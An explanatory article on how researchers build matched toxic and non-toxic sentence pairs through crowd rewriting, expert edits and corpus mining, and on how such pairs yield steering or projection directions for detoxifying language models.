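# Building parallel toxic and non-toxic text pairs for contrastive detoxification directions

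## What matched pairs are and how they become a direction

Detoxifying a language model means reducing how often it produces text that is toxic, such as rude, insulting, threatening or hateful language. Some methods do this without retraining the model. They use example texts to estimate a direction in the space of the model's internal computations that corresponds to toxicity, then alter the computations along that direction. The examples are usually matched pairs, each made up of a toxic text and a non-toxic text that should differ only in toxicity. *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls such texts "parallel" and lists the difficulty of constructing an ideal pair among its method's limitations.

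"That is a stupid idea" and "I disagree with that idea" make a mild toxic and non-toxic pair. Both sentences have five words and reject the same idea. The second removes the insult, but it also replaces the claim that the idea is bad with a statement of the speaker's opinion. For some concepts, the two sentences can differ by a single word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes minimal pairs built from a template and a hundred subjects, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ only in the last word. Insults rarely have polite synonyms, so the writer of a toxicity pair usually has to rebuild the sentence.

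### Activations, layers and heads

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it. An attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. If x(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) the output of the attention module and m(l) the output of the feed-forward network, then

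x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel, each of which outputs its own shorter vector. Any of these intermediate vectors is an activation.

A text has one activation per token at a given layer, so a method needs a rule for reducing them to one vector for the whole text. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a widely used method that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises and adopts, takes the activation at the last token. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, average over all the tokens of the prompt. Methods also use activations from different parts of the model. Li and colleagues read the output of every attention head in every layer, while others read the residual stream at one layer.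 Below, h(text) stands for whichever vector a method uses.

### Why toxicity might be a direction

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction goes back to word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its prominence to a 2013 finding that, in the language models of that time, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If this holds, adding the same fixed vector to any male word's vector leads to its female counterpart. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which extends the idea to activations in general, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

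The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false as stated, because researchers have found features with other shapes. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle. Plenty of evidence, including work on detoxification, supports the weak version, that some features are directions. But as Lee and colleagues object, a result for one feature in one model does not establish anything about other features or other models. Even the classic analogies were unreliable. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the items in one analogy test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

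A third version, the causal one, is the most relevant to matched pairs. It concerns counterfactual pairs, which are texts that differ only in the value of one concept. It claims that the differences between all such pairs lie in a shared subspace, that a linear classifier can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that moving along such a direction would make the attribute more likely without changing causally unrelated attributes. The direction has no set magnitude, since any positive multiple of it points the same way.

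Li and colleagues argue that if counterfactual pairs such as "king" and "queen" share a direction for most concepts, then toxic and non-toxic texts plausibly do too. Theoretical support for this is limited. According to Lee and colleagues, the existing proofs apply only to a model's last layer, whereas steering for sentiment and detoxification works best in the middle layers. Whether a toxicity direction exists at a given place in a given model therefore has to be tested. Li and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 large, a model from 2019. The classifier on one head in the 23rd layer separated toxic from non-toxic texts well, while the classifier on a head in the 12th layer did hardly better than guessing.

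### Two ways to estimate the direction

Subtracting the activation of one member of a pair from that of the other gives a difference vector. The simplest way to turn many of them into a detoxification direction is to average them. With n pairs, the mean-difference estimator is

z = (1/n) Σ [h(non-toxic) − h(toxic)].

With a single pair (n = 1), this is Activation Addition, the method from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), which subtracts the activations of the prompt "Hate" from those of "Love". CAA averages over many pairs, which reduces the influence of any one pair's peculiarities.

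*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a formal justification for using the average. Suppose we want one vector that, when added to the activation of each undesired text, minimizes the expected squared distance to the activation of its desired partner. The best vector is the mean of the differences, whatever the joint distribution of the pairs, provided the means are finite. This result doesn't guarantee that the vector will work well for any single text. If the desired texts are also longer or more formal than the undesired ones, the optimal vector includes that shift as well.

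The singular-vector estimator finds the directions along which the difference vectors are largest. The n difference vectors d form the rows of a matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix factorisation, finds the unit vector v that maximises Σ (d·v)², then the best vector at right angles to it, and so on. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He et al., 2024) uses this estimator in a method called ProFS. ProFS keeps the top two vectors for GPT-2 medium and the top ten for larger models such as Mistral 7B, so the result is a small toxic subspace rather than a single direction.

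Before the decomposition, they remove each difference vector's component along the average non-toxic activation, which they found to correspond to punctuation and very common words. Without this step, the edited GPT-2 produced nonsense, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was 94.9, compared with 32.5 when the step was included.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is closely related to SVD, but it normally subtracts the mean of the data first. Im and Li point out that if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the differences would have no variance and PCA could not find a direction. SVD on the raw differences would return the right direction exactly. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version of PCA that multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random. This brings the mean close to zero, so subtracting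 it has little effect.

SVD and PCA can return either v or −v, so someone has to decide afterwards which one points toward toxic text. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, projects both groups of texts onto v and flips the vector if the desired group has the lower average projection.

### Steering and projection

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it generates text:

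h → h + αz,

where α sets the strength. Li and colleagues add z at each attention head and scale it by how well that head's classifier separates the pairs. They tested GPT-2 large on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that language models may continue in toxic ways, and drew 25 continuations for each opening. The toxicity score of the worst continuation, averaged over the openings, fell from 0.557 to 0.203, while perplexity rose from 27.3 to 37.8. The single pair "Love" and "Hate" did far less on a newer model. In the tests of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, it lowered the toxicity score of LLaMA-3-8B on the same collection from 0.127 to 0.101. On posts from the message board /pol/ the score moved only from 0.323 to 0.305, and perplexity climbed from 19.3 to 48.0.

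Projection deletes the part of an activation that lies along the direction. For a unit vector v,

h → h − (h·v)v.

Uppaal and colleagues apply the same operation once to the model's weights, so the edited model needs no extra computation when it runs. They form the matrix P = Σ vvᵀ from their top singular vectors and replace a weight matrix W in the feed-forward networks of the middle and upper layers with (I − P)W, where I is the identity matrix. In GPT-2 medium, the toxicity score fell from 48.0% to 26.8%, and perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5.

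Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how toxic the text is, while projection removes only each activation's component along the direction. Steering also depends on the direction's sign, whereas projection gives the same result for v and −v. This is one reason singular vectors, whose sign is arbitrary, work well with projection.

### What pairing contributes

The average of the paired differences has a property that is easy to overlook. Written out, it is

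(1/n) Σ [h(non-toxic) − h(toxic)] = (1/n) Σ h(non-toxic) − (1/n) Σ h(toxic).

The right-hand side is the average of one group minus the average of the other, so it doesn't depend on which texts are paired. For example, if two toxic texts lie at 1 and 5 along some axis and their rewrites lie at 2 and 8, the differences are 1 and 3, with a mean of 2. Swapping the rewrites changes the differences to 7 and −3, but the mean is still 2. The identity holds only when the pairing is one-to-one. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) matches each positive activation to its nearest negative one and can reuse a negative, so changing the pairing can change the average.

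Many researchers compute the direction from two separate, unpaired collections. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines the direction this way. When no matched counterfactuals exist, its fallback is to subtract the average of the whole dataset from the average of the examples that show the behaviour.

If it does not matter which toxic text is paired with which non-toxic text, the benefit of matching must come from its effect on the two groups as a whole. Part of that effect is to balance their topics. When each toxic text about football has a non-toxic rewrite about football, football makes up the same share of both groups and largely cancels out in the difference between their averages. If the toxic texts instead come from a sports forum and the non-toxic ones from an encyclopedia, the direction will partly reflect the difference between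 sports and encyclopedia content, and collecting more texts from the same two sources will not fix this.

Xenos and colleagues measured how much damage this can do. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted the texts into five topics, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its texts from a single topic. They computed directions with a variant of the mean difference, subtracting the average of all the concept groups from the average of the target group. With the skewed data, the cosine between the resulting direction and the topic direction was 0.849, where 1 would mean that they coincide, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, which is strong evidence that topic caused the loss. The concepts did not include toxicity, and the skew was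 deliberate, so the size of the effect does not carry over directly to toxicity pairs.

The other benefit is less sampling noise. Suppose texts vary along a topic axis with standard deviation σ, and the two groups have the same expected topic. The average of n texts has variance σ²/n. For two groups of unrelated texts the variances add, and the estimate along the topic axis has variance

2σ²/n.

If each toxic text and its rewrite have topic values that correlate at ρ, the two group averages tend to err in the same direction, and the subtraction cancels most of the shared error. The variance becomes

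2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

The saving, 2ρσ²/n, is twice the covariance divided by n. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proves the same identity for comparing two systems by human ratings, where the gain comes from rating both systems on the same items.

With σ = 3 and n = 20, the standard error is √(18/20) = 0.95 for unrelated texts and √(1.8/20) = 0.30 for matched texts with ρ = 0.9. Reaching 0.30 with unrelated texts would take 200 per group. Texts can also differ along many axes of activation space, and the errors accumulate. Over a hundred independent axes with the same spread, the accidental part of the direction would typically have a length of about 9.5 without matching and 3 with it. Swapping partners after the texts are collected does not undo the gain, because the correlated texts are still there, one in each group.

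Both benefits apply only to properties that the rewrite preserves. If every rewrite is also more formal than its original, averaging will not remove the shift towards formality, however many pairs there are.

The choice of partners does affect the singular-vector estimator, because SVD uses the squares of the individual differences, which do not cancel. In the example with two pairs, exchanging the partners left the mean at 2 but raised the sum of squares from 1 + 9 = 10 to 49 + 9 = 58. In general, the average squared difference along an axis is the square of the mean difference plus the variance of the differences. Along the topic axis above, where the mean difference is zero, this is 2σ²(1 − ρ), or 1.8 for matched texts and about 18 with the partners shuffled. A toxicity shift of constant size s contributes s² along its own axis, so it is the top singular vector only if s exceeds 1.3 for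 matched texts or 4.2 for shuffled ones. Below that threshold, the method returns the topic axis as the toxicity direction.

Uppaal and colleagues model each toxic activation as the sum of a common-word part, a toxic part, a context part and noise, and its non-toxic partner as the same sum without the toxic part. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the context part only if the two texts are a matched pair. Some context remained even with matched pairs. In GPT-2, the top two singular vectors corresponded mostly to swear words and insults, but the third and fourth corresponded to subjects such as news and politics. The number of vectors to keep therefore matters, and the researchers warn that a poor choice can badly damage the model.

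The singular-vector estimator tolerates wrong labels. Swapping the labels in a pair flips the sign of its difference vector, but the estimator depends on the vector's square, which stays the same. Uppaal and colleagues found that ProFS worked almost as well after they flipped the labels of half the pairs. A mean difference would have shrunk to roughly zero, because the flipped vectors would have cancelled the others.

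When the labels are sound, the evidence so far favours the mean difference. Im and Li compared estimators on Llama-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, for seven behaviours such as refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The mean difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven, with 90% on refusal against 64% for PCA of the differences. Their corrigibility plots show why PCA did worse. The differences varied most along a direction nearly at right angles to the one that separated the two groups. The gap looks narrower on more recent models. Xenos and colleagues tested a singular-vector method on Gemma-2-9B, although their method does not use pair differences. It scored below the mean difference on all four benchmarks, by half a point out of 100 on emotion and about five points on truthfulness. Neither comparison used toxicity pairs.

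### Who decides what is toxic

This arithmetic requires texts already sorted into toxic and non-toxic. Human annotators sort some of them, and classifiers trained on annotators' labels sort much of the rest. The Perspective API became the standard tool. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run it as a free service since 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and finds that its definition of toxicity is looser in practice. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions let annotators apply the label on either ground alone. "That is a stupid idea" can therefore count as toxic for its rudeness even if nobody would leave over it. It also gets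 the same score whether the speaker is teasing a friend or dismissing a stranger, because the classifier receives only the text.

The score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are toxic. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the text is twice as bad as one scored 0.4. Researchers turn the score into a label by picking a threshold; Li and colleagues, for example, sort their test prompts at 0.5. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts in which about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts.

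According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until December 31, 2026. After it closes, nobody will be able to use it to rescore pairs that were selected with it. Detoxify, an open-source classifier from 2020, is a common alternative, and Uppaal and colleagues use it to grade the output of their edited models.

Each pair depends on the definition of toxicity used to label it. Li and colleagues had GPT-2 large generate 10,000 texts, used the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic for the toxic halves of their pairs, and later measured the method's success with Perspective again. Their direction therefore primarily captures whatever separates texts that Perspective scores highly from their rewrites. If the classifier has a bias, such as giving high scores to harmless sentences that name an identity, that bias can affect both the pairs and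 the evaluation.

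## Rewrites collected from crowd workers and experts

Toxic sentences are easy to collect from the internet, but non-toxic sentences that make the same point are much harder to find because people rarely post the same remark both with and without the insult. For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) therefore paid crowd workers to write non-toxic versions of thousands of toxic English sentences. They wanted to train systems that rewrite toxic messages automatically, and they knew of no earlier parallel dataset for that task. Researchers only later used such pairs to find directions inside language models. The ParaDetox procedure has since been adapted to at least eight other languages, so its design choices have shaped much of the human-written data.

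### Where the toxic sentences came from

The researchers took 7,000 sentences from each of three collections: comments Jigsaw released for a classification contest, and Reddit and Twitter posts used in an earlier detoxification project. To select them, they trained a classifier on about a million sentences from Jigsaw's datasets and kept only sentences it classified as toxic with confidence above 0.8. They also limited sentences to 5–20 tokens to make them easier to read and rewrite.

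A classifier selected the toxic half of each pair. Its F1 score on Jigsaw's test data was 0.76 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and its maximum is 1), so some harmless sentences reached the workers, who could send them back. For example, they returned "this idea seems to be a rather ignorant one" as not toxic, so they evidently judged toxicity differently from the classifier.

### Rewriting and the two checks

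The work ran on Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, as three separate tasks.

In the rewriting task, workers saw a toxic sentence and had to write a version that no longer sounded offensive but kept the meaning. In the researchers' example, "You realize that's stupid, don't you?" becomes "Do you realize that's wrong?" Three workers received each sentence, so it could have up to three rewrites. The accepted rewrites of "so why would anyone believe this moron?" replaced "this moron" with "this person" and "somebody like him".

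Workers could also choose "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason: the text was meaningless, it was not offensive, or removing the offense would change the meaning. The researchers reasoned that without this option, workers would have to invent rewrites for impossible sentences, and many of those rewrites would be poor. One of their examples is "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", which has no content apart from the insult, so a polite version would have to be a different question.

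In the meaning check, workers saw the original next to the rewrite and answered yes or no to whether the two meant the same. This also removed nonsensical rewrites, since they don't preserve the original's meaning. Rewrites that passed went on to the toxicity check, where workers saw only the rewrite and answered whether it contained offenses or swear words. Three to five workers judged each item, depending on how well they agreed. The researchers combined the answers with the Dawid–Skene method, which gives more weight to workers who often agree with the others, and discarded any item whose final label had a confidence of 90% or less.

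A yes-or-no question about whether a rewrite preserves meaning can miss partial losses. One pair passed even though the rewrite, "somebody like him", drops the claim that the man is a fool. The workers treated the insult as tone rather than as part of the meaning.

### Pay and quality control

A page of five rewriting tasks was worth $0.02, and workers were paid only for rewrites that passed both checks. An "I can't rewrite" answer earned money only if at least one other worker gave it for the same sentence. This rule discourages people from skipping hard sentences, but it also penalises a careful worker who declines a sentence that the other two attempt. Workers therefore have an incentive to submit a rewrite that others will accept, even when they think the sentence can't be rewritten.

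Workers earned $0.02 per page of twelve items for checking meaning and $0.01 per page for checking toxicity, plus an extra cent if their accuracy exceeded 90%. All checkers first had to pass a training set and an exam, and they occasionally answered control questions with known answers.

Control questions do not work for rewriting because many answers are acceptable, so the researchers relied on mechanical rules. They banned anyone who submitted a copy of the original, an answer shorter than three tokens or more than twice the original length, or text with too many non-words. Unfamiliar words usually split into several tokens, so they treated an answer with twice as many tokens as words as suspect. Workers who skipped ten pages in a row or answered implausibly fast also lost access. These rules catch cheating but not clumsy or over-polite rewrites, which only the later checks could stop.

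### What the workers produced

At least one rewrite survived for 12,610 of the 21,000 sentences, or 60%. The corpus has 20,437 rewrites, an average of 1.62 per sentence, and cost $811.55, about four cents per rewrite. The researchers set aside 671 sentences with one rewrite each as a test set and checked these by hand, removing any that were still toxic or should not have been rewritten. They did not do this extra check on the other 11,939.

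Workers produced an accepted rewrite for 71% of the Reddit sentences and 66% of the Twitter sentences, but only 44% of the Jigsaw sentences. Jigsaw had more sentences that none of the workers who tried could rewrite, and the checkers also rejected more of the attempts. Swearing probably explains much of the gap. Deleting or replacing the most common swear words made up 28% of edits to the Reddit sentences and 22% for Twitter, but only 3% for Jigsaw. Workers can often just delete a swear word, but other kinds of insult usually need rewording. Across all three sources, workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, though nobody had told them to keep edits small. Some changes, such as spelling corrections, were unrelated to toxicity.

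The corpus has more rewrites for some sentences than for others, which matters when computing a direction from it. An average over all 20,437 pairs gives a sentence with three accepted rewrites three times the weight of a sentence with one. Since the sentences with three rewrites are the ones that every worker managed to detoxify, the average leans toward the easiest cases. Keeping one rewrite per sentence avoids this but discards some data. Logacheva and colleagues got about the same performance when they trained a rewriting system on a single, randomly chosen rewrite per sentence.

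The two halves also have different kinds of authors. Internet users wrote every toxic sentence spontaneously, and paid workers wrote every non-toxic one by editing someone else's text. The researchers hypothesize that the rewrites differ from spontaneous polite comments in vocabulary and syntax, as translations differ from original writing, but say this still needs testing. If they are right, the averaged difference between the halves partly reflects the contrast between spontaneous and rewritten text.

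### Filtering pairs out of ParaNMT

The same researchers also looked for existing pairs in ParaNMT, a corpus of about 50 million English paraphrase pairs that Wieting and Gimpel produced by machine translation and published in 2018. In a corpus that large, some sentences should by chance have both a rude and a polite version.

The search began with two automatic filters. They kept a pair only if the toxicity classifier marked one sentence as toxic and the other as neutral, and if the similarity score supplied with the corpus was between 0.65 and 0.8. The researchers found that sentences in lower-scoring pairs often differed in meaning, while those in higher-scoring pairs were so alike that both were toxic or neither was. About 500,000 pairs, 1% of the corpus, passed both filters.

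The researchers drew 6,000 of these at random and sent them to crowd workers. The workers did not need to rewrite anything, but they checked both sentences in each pair to confirm that one was toxic and the other was not. This is stricter than the procedure for fresh rewrites, in which the checkers never judged the toxic original. After the meaning check, 1,393 pairs (23%) remained.

Checking 1,000 candidates cost $17.40, while rewriting and checking 1,000 sentences cost $41.18. Because so many candidates failed, a usable sentence cost nearly the same either way, $0.08 from checking and $0.07 from rewriting. The main advantage of checking is scale. If the 23% pass rate held for all 500,000 candidates, checking them would yield about 116,000 good pairs for about $8,700, but the researchers checked only 6,000.

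The mined pairs match less closely than the rewritten pairs. They differ in 2.54 places on average, nearly twice as many, and fewer than 3% of the differences involve common swear words. The translation software also made accidental changes unrelated to toxicity. These harm the singular-vector estimator more than the mean difference, where they can cancel out.

Fresh rewrites also produced a better rewriting system than mined pairs did. The researchers trained the language model BART separately on each corpus, and six language researchers judged the output on 200 test sentences. The version trained on ParaDetox wrote a non-toxic, faithful and fluent sentence in 76% of cases, compared with 50% for the version trained on the checked ParaNMT pairs. The comparison favours ParaDetox, which supplied far more training data as well as the test sentences. With only 1,000 ParaDetox examples, fewer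 than the mined corpus had, the gap on a combined automatic score narrowed to 0.62 against 0.55. Training on all 500,000 unchecked ParaNMT candidates gave 0.48, lower than training on only the 1,400 checked pairs.

### Moving to other languages

In *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko (2024) turned the procedure into three steps for use in any language and tried them on Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. The first step is to find toxic sentences, either in an existing labelled dataset or by searching ordinary posts for listed toxic words. These words must make up less than half of a sentence, so that some content remains after they are removed. The second is to machine-translate the instructions and have native speakers correct them. The third is to adapt the platform's language tests and control questions to the new language.

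The instructions also became more explicit. Workers who checked meaning learned that the two sentences need not be identical, because one may be offensive while the other gives the same information in a neutral tone. Those who checked toxicity learned that an inoffensive text may still be critical and negative. Under the Ukrainian and Spanish rewriting instructions, workers were also supposed to keep a text's positive or negative tone but did not need to correct its mistakes. These additions concern sentiment and spelling, which could otherwise change along with toxicity. Workers were still free to correct mistakes, however.

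The share of sentences that received rewrites varied widely by language. The Ukrainian team started from tweets containing words on a list of obscenities and obtained rewrites for 2,122 of 2,700. In Spanish, where more of the sentences came from hate speech data, 337 of 720 received rewrites. In Russian, workers rejected 65% of 30,000 sentences as unsuitable, and 8,500 ended up with a rewrite. Prices also rose. Workers were now paid $0.15 per page of rewriting, and the 565 Spanish rewrites cost $278, about twelve times the English price per rewrite. To check quality, three native speakers per language reviewed 100 random pairs and found fewer than 10% unacceptable. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.90 for Ukrainian and 0.85 for Russian but only 0.67 for Spanish.

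TextDetox, a competition for rewriting systems, then extended the collection to nine languages. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,000 pairs for each of English, Russian, Ukrainian, Spanish, German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese. For the last five, small teams of native speakers replaced the crowd, and each team worked a little differently. In Chinese, a colleague checked all the rewrites, and any that failed were redone. The Hindi team shortened posts of more than 25 words before detoxifying them, so some of the toxic halves are also edited text. The 2025 competition added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), for a total of 15 languages, according to the organisers' call for participants, *TextDetox CLEF 2025*.

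Moving from crowds to small teams makes the direction more likely to pick up one writer's habits. Two people wrote all the German rewrites, with each sentence rewritten by only one of them, and the Hindi and Amharic teams also had two members each. If one writer habitually replaces insults with the same stock phrase, that phrase will appear in hundreds of the non-toxic halves and almost none of the toxic ones, so it becomes part of the direction. Crowd workers have habits too, but these are more likely to differ from one worker to the next.

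The 2024 organisers defined toxicity narrowly, as vulgar or profane language, and excluded hateful attacks on people or groups. The data are broader than this definition, since the same label covers swearing in some languages and name-calling in others. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, used GPT-4 to extract the most frequent toxic expressions in each language, and native speakers reviewed the results. The top five in Amharic were words for dumb, idiot, dog, devil and trash. In English, four of the five were swear words and the other was "idiot".

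Rewriters also removed toxicity differently across languages. The same researchers had GPT-4 briefly describe how each toxic text was changed, and sorted the answers into deletions, rephrasings and insertions. Deletions made up 60% of the Spanish edits but only 14% of the Chinese ones, where 84% were rephrasings. English fell in between, with 27% deletions and 60% rephrasings. Insertions made up no more than 14% of the edits in any language. A direction computed from the Spanish pairs would largely reflect the absence of certain words, while one from the Chinese pairs would reflect the contrast between harsh words and milder substitutes, and pooling the languages would blend the two.

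### Expert rewriters

For *APPDIA*, Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani (2022) chose expertise over scale and paid three sociolinguists $30 an hour to rewrite Reddit comments. A classifier had marked each comment as offensive when it appeared, and the forum's moderators had later removed it. Neither signal would have been enough alone, since more than 60% of removed comments may have broken some other rule without being offensive. Unlike ParaDetox, the dataset also includes the post or comment that each one answered, so readers can see what provoked it.

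The experts followed a written protocol. They first discarded comments that were inoffensive or that no rewrite could make inoffensive while preserving the original intent. For the rest, they tried a local change, removing or replacing the offensive words. For example, they changed "Because you're an idiot" to "because you're not competent", which keeps the accusation but drops the name-calling. They paraphrased the whole comment only when local changes failed. ParaDetox workers also often made small edits, but without being told to.

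Rewrites could preserve intent and still cut much of the text. One expert reduced "Really bad stance. What an unbelievable moron you are." to "This is a really bad stance." The rewrite keeps the criticism of the argument but drops the insult to its author. An insult that takes up a whole sentence has to be deleted rather than reworded, so the non-toxic half of the pair is also much shorter.

About 5,800 comments yielded 1,981 rewrites, or 34%. Nobody checked these rewrites separately for meaning and toxicity, as crowd workers did for ParaDetox. The researchers relied on the experts' judgement and two automatic measures. The rewrites kept much of the original wording, and the offensiveness classifier rated 68% of them as inoffensive. The other 32% are not necessarily failures, because the classifier also flagged harmless sentences on sensitive subjects, including one that defended victims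 of sexual violence. Without a human check, nobody can tell how many rewrites were still offensive, so anyone who wants clean non-toxic halves for a direction would have to check them again.

The pairs are also unevenly spread across topics. Political forums supplied 1,299 of the 1,981 pairs, and two forums on gender supplied just 37. Atwell and colleagues explain that the gender forums had little traffic and that their removed comments were often too toxic to make inoffensive while keeping the original intent. The procedure therefore lost pairs where the language was most extreme.

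### Which toxicity gets through

All of these projects let people decline to rewrite a sentence, and many sentences were dropped. The table gives the share of candidate sentences that received a rewrite.

| Corpus | Origin of the candidates | Candidates | With a rewrite | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiParaDetox, Ukrainian | Tweets with listed obscene words | 2,700 | 2,122 | 79% |
| TextDetox, Chinese | Comments with one to five listed toxic words | 1,380 | 1,031 | 75% |
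| ParaDetox, Reddit | Posts with a high toxicity score | 7,000 | 4,947 | 71% |
| ParaDetox, Twitter | Posts with a high toxicity score | 7,000 | 4,609 | 66% |
| TextDetox, Arabic | Several hate and abuse datasets | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |
| MultiParaDetox, Spanish | Hate speech data and tweets with toxic words | 720 | 337 | 47% |
| ParaDetox, Jigsaw | Comments with a high toxicity score | 7,000 | 3,054 | 44% |
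| TextDetox, Hindi | Posts labelled offensive or profane | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| APPDIA | Offensive comments removed by moderators | about 5,800 | 1,981 | 34% |
| TextDetox, Amharic | Tweets labelled offensive | 2,995 | 1,000 | 33% |
| TextDetox, German | Offensive or hateful comments, mostly political | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |
| MultiParaDetox, Russian | Comments labelled toxic | 30,000 | 8,500 | 28% |

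The rates are not strictly comparable, because three workers attempted each ParaDetox sentence, while a single annotator usually decided in German or Amharic, and the TextDetox teams were aiming for about 1,000 pairs per language. Even so, the two collections that started from lists of toxic words had the highest rates, and collections of hateful or political comments had lower rates. The process tended to keep sentences that were toxic because of a few separable words and lose those that were toxic because of what they claimed.

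According to the limitations section of MultiParaDetox, the task is paraphrasing "from the rude to neutral style", and a message that is toxic in itself can hardly be reworded without changing its meaning. Sarcasm and racism would need a different definition of the task. These exclusions make sense for a rewriting system, which should leave a sentence alone if it cannot improve it, but they are more of a problem for a detoxification direction, because the model that needs detoxifying can produce contemptuous text without rude words.

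By late 2024, two teams had used the English ParaDetox pairs to make language models less toxic, according to Dementieva and colleagues. When a direction is computed by subtracting one half of each pair from the other, whatever the halves share largely cancels. For example, one worker rewrote "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" by replacing "idiots" with "people". Both halves contain the complaint about other people's beliefs, so the difference mostly reflects the effect of one word. A hostile message that survives the rewrite cancels in the same way, and a sentence whose hostile message cannot survive a rewrite produces no pair. The direction therefore contains little information about hostile messages.

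Most of the corpora are limited to single sentences of roughly 5 to 20 words, without the surrounding conversation. This also excludes threats that build up over a paragraph and remarks that are cruel only as replies to what came before.

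## Minimal edits and masking of toxic words

Most of the crowd workers' rewrites differed from the toxic original by only a word or two, although nobody had asked for small changes. Counterfactual editing requires the editor to change as few words as possible while flipping the text's label from toxic to non-toxic, or the reverse. The two texts share every word the editor leaves alone, so their topic and sentence structure stay almost the same. A program can also create pairs without a writer by blanking out toxic words one by one and using the remaining text as the non-toxic version.

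### Editing until the label flips

The idea comes from research on film reviews. A classifier may learn that the word "horror" signals a negative review because horror films got poor reviews in its training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people edit reviews by hand to remove such accidental correlations. If someone turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one without changing the genre, "horror" appears under both labels and no longer predicts either.

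The researchers drew 2,500 reviews, half of them positive, and gave each to two workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. The workers had to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. They swapped adjectives, added qualifiers, put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%. They then picked one revision per review at random, which left 2,440 pairs.

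A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews labelled 80% of other original reviews correctly, but only 51% of revised ones, which is no better than guessing. Doubling the number of original reviews raised accuracy on revised reviews to just 54%. Adding revised reviews instead raised accuracy to 84% on originals and 87% on revisions.

BERT, a 2018 language model that turns text into vectors, still learned to tell original reviews from revised ones with 77% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In this corpus, the signs of editing do little harm to a direction, because workers edited texts from each label into the other, so both labels have the same share of edited texts. Collections of abusive text often lack this balance. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) notes that the available sexism data contain only edits from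 sexist to non-sexist. In such data, as in ParaDetox, every edited text is harmless, so the direction also captures signs of editing.

A text can have more than one minimal edit. Kaushik and colleagues compared which positions the two workers had changed in each review. The overlap averaged 26%, falling from 42% for the shortest reviews to 16% for the longest. The difference vector can therefore depend on who edits the text, even when the editors follow the same instructions.

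### Flipping hate labels

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, produced about 15,000 counterfactual edits of hateful and harmless posts. Twenty trained annotators, paid £16 an hour, wrote posts designed to fool a hate speech classifier, which the researchers retrained after each round. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries. From the second round on, half of the entries were edited versions of the other half, with the opposite label.

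The guidelines required each edit to be realistic, clearly meet the criteria for the new label, and add variety to the dataset. Within those limits, annotators had to change as little as possible. A second annotator checked every edit, and an expert reviewed those that the checker rejected or flagged. The researchers later found only 18 edits that had failed to flip the label.

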